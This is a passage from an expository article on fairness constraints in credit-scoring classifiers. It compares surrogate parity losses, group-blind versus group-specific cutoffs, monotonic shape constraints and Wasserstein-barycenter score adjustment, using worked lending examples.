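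One popular substitute is the hinge function. If z is how far a score is above the cutoff, the hinge function is 1 + z, or 0 if 1 + z is negative. An example with just two people in each group shows how it can fail.

| z in group A | z in group B | Approval rates (A, B) | Average hinge value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 1 and 1 | 50%, 100% | 2, 2 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 and −2 | 50%, 50% | 2, 1 |

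In the first row, the substitute shows no gap, although the lender approves group B at twice the rate of group A. In the second row, the approval rates are equal, but the substitute shows a gap. A training method could close that gap by lowering the best score in group A from 3 to 1, without changing any decision.

In *SLIDE*, Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022) propose a function that is 0 up to the cutoff, rises to 1 over a short interval and stays there. It miscounts only people whose scores are just above the cutoff. They prove that if the interval shrinks at a suitable rate as the data grow, the trained classifier eventually satisfies the real constraint. The function isn't convex, so training might settle on a solution that is not the best, but standard methods worked well in their experiments.

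The blind method that Lipton and colleagues tested also relies on a substitute constraint, which reduces the correlation between group and score. This is why it reached at most 77.6% on the admissions data, whereas Divol and Gaucher's rule can in theory reach exact parity without using group membership. A better substitute would fix the approval rates but would not help the women who lost their places, because equal approval rates don't determine which applicants are approved.

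### A comparison of inequality within groups

*Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, August 2026) compares several ways of training a fair classifier. Dentcheva and Tian's own method calculates a separate loss for each group and label and adds a penalty when some of these losses are above the average. It has no fairness constraint, whereas the alternatives add explicit ones to the same kind of linear classifier.

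Every method was run 100 times on census data about income and public health insurance. In some of the income runs, 20% of the training examples were assigned the wrong sex or race. Every constraint-based method produced slightly more inequality within groups than an ordinary classifier did, though the increases on the insurance data were all below 0.4%. The new method reduced inequality within groups. On the income data, the reduction was about 3% when the groups were men and women and more than 5% when they were races. On the insurance data, it was 10% or 11%.

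The index behind these figures assigns each person a benefit of 0 for a wrong rejection, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a wrong approval, then measures how unequal the benefits are. For a single group, the index equals the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their average.

With a fixed number of approvals, this index rises whenever the group loss ℓ, the share of decisions that are wrong, rises. This is because the average benefit is fixed at 1 + a − π, where a is the approval rate and π is the share who would repay, and the variance is ℓ − (a − π)². The index therefore rises when a loan moves from a repayer to a defaulter. But it uses outcomes rather than probabilities, so it can stay the same when the order is broken. If B1 and B2 would both repay, the index is the same whichever of them gets the loan.

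When the number of approvals can change, the index can improve even as lending gets worse. Suppose again that, of the five group B applicants in the original ten, the two most likely to repay do so and the other three default.

| Loans in group B | Wrong approvals | Average benefit | Variance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best three | 1 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.056 |
| All five | 3 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.047 |

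Approving everyone gives a lower index even though the variance is higher, because the index divides the variance by twice the square of the average benefit. Each wrong approval counts as a benefit of 2, so the two extra ones raise that average. A similar effect may explain part of the new method's advantage, since a penalty for differences between labels can change how many people a classifier approves. On the insurance data, Dentcheva and Tian found that this penalty considerably improved their other fairness measures, while the penalty for differences between groups barely affected them.

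The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of statistical parity, because some of the constraint-based methods enforced equal opportunity or a stricter constraint that also equalises the rate of wrong approvals. The comparison shows that constraints during training can make decisions within groups a little more uneven, but it doesn't show how often they favour a higher-risk applicant over a lower-risk one.

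### Arguments for and against blindness

Separate cutoffs have practical advantages beyond accuracy. Lipton and colleagues point out that policymakers can understand and debate a pair of cutoffs more easily than the settings of a training method. The lender's probabilities also keep their meaning, because it estimates them before adjusting for fairness. The lender can also promise that nobody in group B will lose a loan it would otherwise have approved. Economists make a related argument that someone who wants to help a group should not hide group membership from the predictor. All of this depends on good estimates for each group, which a lender may not have for a small group.

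The best argument for blindness is that it gives people who submit identical applications the same answer. Under parity with separate cutoffs, the lender in the ten-applicant example rejects someone with a 60% chance of repaying and approves someone with a 40% chance, and the only reason it can give is their groups. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that people may see this as discrimination in itself.

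They also suggest that blind methods fit the US Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few minority candidates did well, and the Court ruled against the city. But an employer may still consider a test's effects on different groups while designing it. Choosing a scorecard's features and weights in advance looks more like designing a test than changing its results.

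Blindness can also restrain a lender with bad intentions. The lender with reversed payoffs gained 2p − 1 from approving someone in group A and 1 − 2p from approving someone in group B. If it sees only that an applicant has a chance q of being in group A, and p is the same in either group for people with those features, approval is worth

q(2p − 1) + (1 − q)(1 − 2p) = (2q − 1)(2p − 1).

As long as q is above 1/2, the lender prefers good risks, including members of group B who have the same features. It prefers defaulters only when the features indicate group B, and this preference also hurts any members of group A who have those features.

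This protection is strongest when the features reveal little about the group, but a blind lender must then distort its scores most to reach parity. When the features reveal the group almost completely, parity barely disturbs the ranking of applicants within each group, but the ill-intentioned lender can identify members of group B nearly as well as if it could use group membership directly.

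## Other rules that keep the likeliest repayers first

A strictly monotonic loss gives the lender a reason to approve the applicants most likely to repay first within each group, because replacing a repayer with a defaulter always increases the loss. Other proposals restrict how the lender makes or uses its scores. They come from economists, machine learning engineers and statisticians, most of whom were working on different problems.

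### Changing the cutoffs but not the prediction

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness should change the cutoffs and leave the prediction unchanged. Their planner is a decision maker, such as a college, that cares about the quality of the people it selects and about how many come from a disadvantaged group. For loans, its payoff is

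W(m, n_A, n_B),

where m is the average repayment probability of the people approved, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of loans in each group. The key assumption is that W rises with m whenever the two numbers stay the same. A planner who wants equity also prefers, for a given m and a given total, that more of the loans go to group B.

If the planner has settled on three loans per group, it can improve only m, which is highest when the loans go to the three people in each group most likely to repay. The same is true for any other numbers of loans, so the best choice always follows the order of p within each group. How much the planner favours group B affects only how many loans each group gets, and therefore the cutoffs. The planner has no reason to want a less accurate p.

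In an empirical example on college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues find that letting the predictor use race can make the results both fairer and more efficient. A race-blind predictor, like any classifier shared between groups, may rank members of the smaller group in the wrong order.

US law limits how colleges and lenders can apply this result. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, and Regulation B bars lenders from considering race or sex.

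The assumption about W also excludes some reasonable aims. A planner who wanted borrowers in both groups to repay at the same rate might prefer a lower m, because better borrowers in group A could widen the gap in repayment rates.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, use a more specific payoff. Each approved applicant adds ψp, where ψ is a weight that depends on the applicant's group, and a cap limits the number of approvals. The planner approves the people with the highest ψp. With the ten applicants, six loans and equal weights, group A gets four loans and group B gets two. Each group gets three when group B's weight is between 1.5 and 2.67 times group A's. Above 1.5, an applicant in group B with p = 0.40 ranks higher than one in group A with p = 0.60. In that range, the planner reaches parity without a fairness constraint, and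 anyone who objects can dispute the weights.

Rambachan and colleagues note that the weights could depend on other features too, and the cutoffs would then vary with those features. With such weights, the planner may deliberately lend to someone less likely to repay before someone more likely to repay in the same group. For example, if the planner gives double weight to first-time borrowers, one with p = 0.40 counts for 0.80 and gets a loan before an experienced borrower with p = 0.70.

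They also prove that the planner should use biased records unless it believes the recorded outcomes reveal nothing about the real ones. With enough data, it can predict the recorded outcomes as accurately as possible and then correct for the bias it believes they contain. The order within each group is then only as accurate as that correction.

### When the lender's aims differ from the regulator's

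In the second half of the same paper, private lenders make the decisions, and some of them give less weight to results in group B. The regulator can only forbid lenders to use certain characteristics, including group membership. It can't set cutoffs or approval rates.

A discriminating lender that knows each applicant's group sets a higher cutoff for group B, but it still approves that group's likeliest repayers first. Banning the use of group membership can destroy this order. Suppose the lender values a repaid loan half as much in group B as in group A. If it has to guess the group, it ranks applicants by

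p × (1 − ½ × the chance of being in group B).

For example, one member of group B has p = 0.70 and lives in a district where 90% of applicants belong to group B, which gives a score of 0.385. Another member of group B has p = 0.60 and lives in a district where only 20% of applicants belong to group B, which gives a score of 0.54. The second applicant gets the loan despite being less likely to repay. The district has no bearing on repayment, and the lender uses it only to guess the applicant's group.

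The regulator can prevent this by allowing only characteristics that predict repayment. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the characteristics associated with a lower p are more common in group B. The lender's discount is then largest for applicants with the lowest p, so ranking by the discounted score gives the same order as ranking by p. A discriminating lender therefore has to make the same decisions as any other lender with the same applicants and number of loans.

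To write such a rule, the regulator has to know which characteristics predict repayment. If lenders disclose their data, training method and decision rule, the regulator can find this out, and discrimination in the model falls to zero. If they disclose only the decision rule, the regulator can't tell whether a lender uses the district to predict default or to screen out group B, and some discrimination remains.

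*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), which three of the same researchers wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, suggests that outsiders repeat the training and check whether they can predict much better than the firm does. It also recommends comparing the training sample with the wider pool of applicants. Repeating the training on the same data would not expose an employer that hired the least productive minority workers for a while and then trained an algorithm on their record, much like the lender that gives group B a bad repayment history.

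Ordinary prejudice can have the opposite effect on the data. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of judges who hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. The Black defendants they release are lower-risk than the white ones, and an algorithm trained on released defendants will learn this difference.

The result about audits depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the regulator wants only to stop discrimination and has no further preference for equity, so there is no approval target. A lender that dislikes group B lends to fewer of its members and doesn't need to pick the worst ones to satisfy parity. The model also assumes that group membership adds nothing to a prediction once the other relevant characteristics are known, which is hard to reconcile with the college admissions example.

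Finally, the lender and the regulator have to agree on what to predict. The shorter paper describes an algorithm meant to direct the sickest American patients to extra care. It predicted medical costs instead of health, which produced large racial disparities in enrolment. Cost may have been chosen for convenience, or it may have been what hospitals and insurers really cared about. A lender that ranks applicants by how much it expects to collect could likewise put likely defaulters first and still pass an audit of its predictions' accuracy.

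### Scores that never fall when a merit rises

A flexible model can misrank people even when nobody intends it to. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, prevent some of these errors by restricting how a score responds to its inputs. Let z be a merit, such as a test result, and x all the other inputs. The score f has to satisfy

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

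If two people differ only in z, the one with the higher z never gets the lower score. This constraint can favour the less fortunate if z measures something like poverty.

The first experiment used law students' college grades and their scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, to predict whether they would pass the bar exam. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, a neural network scored some with a grade average of 2.7 above others with 3.5. A constrained model, which added together a rising curve for grades and another for LSAT scores, avoided such reversals. It was right 94.97% of the time on new data, compared with 94.89% for the network. The constraint did not reduce accuracy, but there was little to lose, because about 94.9% of the students passed and predicting that everybody would pass is about as accurate.

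Their credit example used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. An unconstrained model predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months behind on their bills than among those two or three months behind. Only 122 customers in the training data were three or more months behind, so the model had fitted noise. The constraint left accuracy almost unchanged in a model with two inputs, but lowered accuracy on new data from 82.0% to 80.9% in a model with 24. Wang and Gupta attribute this drop to chance because accuracy on the training data barely fell. They may be right, but the drop amounts to about 70 more wrong predictions among the 6,000 test customers.

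#### A different kind of monotonicity

This property describes how a score changes with an applicant's features, while a monotonic loss describes how the lender's objective changes with mistakes. Either can hold without the other. For example, the law school network had an ordinary training objective but still produced reversals.

The lender with reversed payoffs in group B shows the opposite combination. If its score must rise strictly with p within each group, it can no longer pick the worst three applicants in group B. Its best option under parity is then to approve everyone, for a payoff of 2.3. But the constraint as written also allows equal scores, so the lender could give everyone in group B the same score, approve four of them at random, and approve the best four in group A, for a payoff of 2.66. If it could break ties however it liked, it could still choose the worst three in group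 B.

Even a score that strictly rises with p can rank people in the same group out of order, because the constraint compares only people who are otherwise identical. For example, the scorecard with a bonus for a credit union account rises with p but ranks B2 above B1, even though B1 is more likely to repay.

The constraint can also conflict with accurate probabilities. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7. If it is a good university, a 2.7 may indicate a better student than a 3.0 does, and a score that can't fall as grades rise would then rank some people in the wrong order.

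#### Shape constraints and parity

A score can satisfy the constraint and still be far from parity. In Wang and Gupta's counterexample, students with one value of a feature score 1.5 at each of two poverty levels, and the other students' scores average 0. At the less poor level, 90% of students have that value, compared with 10% at the poorer level, so the average scores are 1.35 and 0.15.

They do prove a limit on the gap. If f is never negative and never lower for group B than for group A when the other inputs are the same, then

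average score in A ≤ C × average score in B,

where C is the largest ratio between how common any combination of inputs is in group A and how common it is in group B. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a good credit history, which 60% of group A and 20% of group B have. C is then 3, and group A's approval rate is exactly three times group B's. The guarantee holds but is not very reassuring.

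The constraint did narrow gaps in data on 619,327 funding requests from schoolteachers. It required that scores not fall as a school's poverty or the number of students helped rose. With all 28 inputs, the largest shortfall for a poorer group of schools dropped from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points. Both figures are small, and with more than two groups the constraint can widen the gap between a particular pair.

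Parity does not guarantee a sensible score either. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that accepts all men above 5 feet 8 inches and all women below it. If that height divides both sexes in half, the acceptance rates are equal. The team takes the tallest men and the shortest women, just as a lender can satisfy parity by approving the most creditworthy applicants from one group and the least creditworthy from the other. Requiring that the score never fall as height increases would rule out this policy.

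#### Avoiding resentment

Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, add a requirement that the score ignore group membership. They want to avoid two kinds of *resentment*. People experience class resentment if they would have scored higher with the same qualifications in another group, and score resentment if someone with objectively worse qualifications scores higher than they do. A score is *monotonically fair* if it causes neither.

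Their simulation shows why a blind parity penalty needs this protection. Everyone has a single qualification, and the majority's values are more widely spread, so most of the highest values belong to the majority. With no penalty, the odds of acceptance are 2.58 times as high for the majority. A parity penalty reduces this ratio to 1.13, but does so by giving everyone with a qualification between 0.9 and 4.0 a lower chance of acceptance than people at 0.9. A monotonically fair classifier reaches 1.11 without this reversal. It makes acceptance less certain for the most qualified people and possible for some who are less qualified.

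A neural network follows the monotonicity rule if the first-layer weights on merits and all later weights are kept positive. In tests on law school, criminal justice and German credit data, networks with the rule mostly had similar or slightly lower accuracy than those without it at the same level of parity. On the law school data, a network with a strong parity penalty but without the rule gave some applicants a better chance if their LSAT score was lower, because women had higher grades and lower LSAT scores than men.

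With the ten applicants, however, this rule and exact parity are almost incompatible. Suppose the score is based on p alone. Each person in group A is at least as likely to repay as the person of the same rank in group B, so a blind rule that never favours a lower p gives group A at least as many loans. The numbers are equal only if both people in each pair have the same chance of approval. The pairs' ranges of p overlap, so everyone from p = 0.10 to p = 0.95 must have the same chance. The lender would then do best to approve all ten, for an expected gain of 1.9, compared with 3.3 under separate cutoffs. Cole and Williamson avoid this result by treating parity as a penalty to trade off against accuracy rather than a strict requirement.

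### Mapping both groups to the same scores

If the lender can use group membership, it can reach exact parity and keep the order by adjusting the scores themselves. Xu and Strohmer's method, which averages the probabilities of people with the same rank, is an example. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derive the formula for groups of any size. For two groups, with g as each group's share of the population, a person's new score is

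g_A × (p at the same rank in A) + g_B × (p at the same rank in B).

They prove that no other score with the same distribution in both groups has a smaller average squared change. That shared distribution is a *Wasserstein barycenter*, a kind of average of the two original distributions.

If group A is three times as large as group B, with the same mix of applicants as before, the formula gives these scores.

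| Rank in group | p in A | p in B | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The formula preserves order within each group because a higher rank never corresponds to a lower p in either group, so moving up in rank can't lower the weighted average. Under Chzhen and colleagues' assumption that probabilities vary smoothly, a higher p gives a strictly higher new score. Divol and Gaucher state that this optimal score satisfies parity and preserves order.

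With a cutoff of 1/2, the lender approves the top four ranks in each group, including the group B applicant with p = 0.30. This is the same choice that a profit-seeking lender makes under parity when group A is this large. The two rules agree because the new score exceeds the lender's ordinary cutoff t exactly when

g_A(p_A − t) + g_B(p_B − t) > 0,

that is, when adding that rank in both groups raises the lender's total gain. The lender can also change its cutoff without calculating the scores again.

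However, the new score is no longer a repayment probability. The fourth applicant in group B has a score of 0.53 but a 30% chance of repaying, so a lender that used the new score to set interest rates would charge far too little. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend leaving the prediction unchanged and using a separate cutoff for each group, which leads to the same loans and keeps the original probabilities available for pricing.

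In practice, the lender has to estimate each group's distribution, but this requires only applicants' predicted scores, not their repayment records. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the largest gap in approval rates at any cutoff has an expected value of at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. For 10,000 people, that is about 6 percentage points. The bound holds however bad the original predictor is, so a lender whose scores rank group B backwards would still reach approximate parity while approving the group B applicants least likely to repay first.

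Xu and Strohmer also object that group membership has to stay attached to every application until the final adjustment, and could leak. Their alternative adjusts the data before training, so later users do not need to know anyone's group.

Making the two distributions exactly equal can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) instead limits the distance between them. The effect on individuals depends on how the lender measures distance. Under one measure, the gap at every rank shrinks by the same proportion; under another, every gap shrinks by the same amount until it reaches zero; and under a third, only the gaps that exceed a maximum shrink.

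With two equal-sized groups and a maximum gap of 0.15, the fourth applicants in the ten-person example, who have p = 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B, would get scores of 0.525 and 0.375. The third applicants would get 0.675 and 0.525. Everyone keeps their rank, and with a cutoff of 1/2 the lender approves four people in group A and three in group B, for an expected gain of 3.5. But the approval rates are 80% and 60%, so a small gap in scores can still leave a larger gap in approval rates if several people are close to the cutoff.
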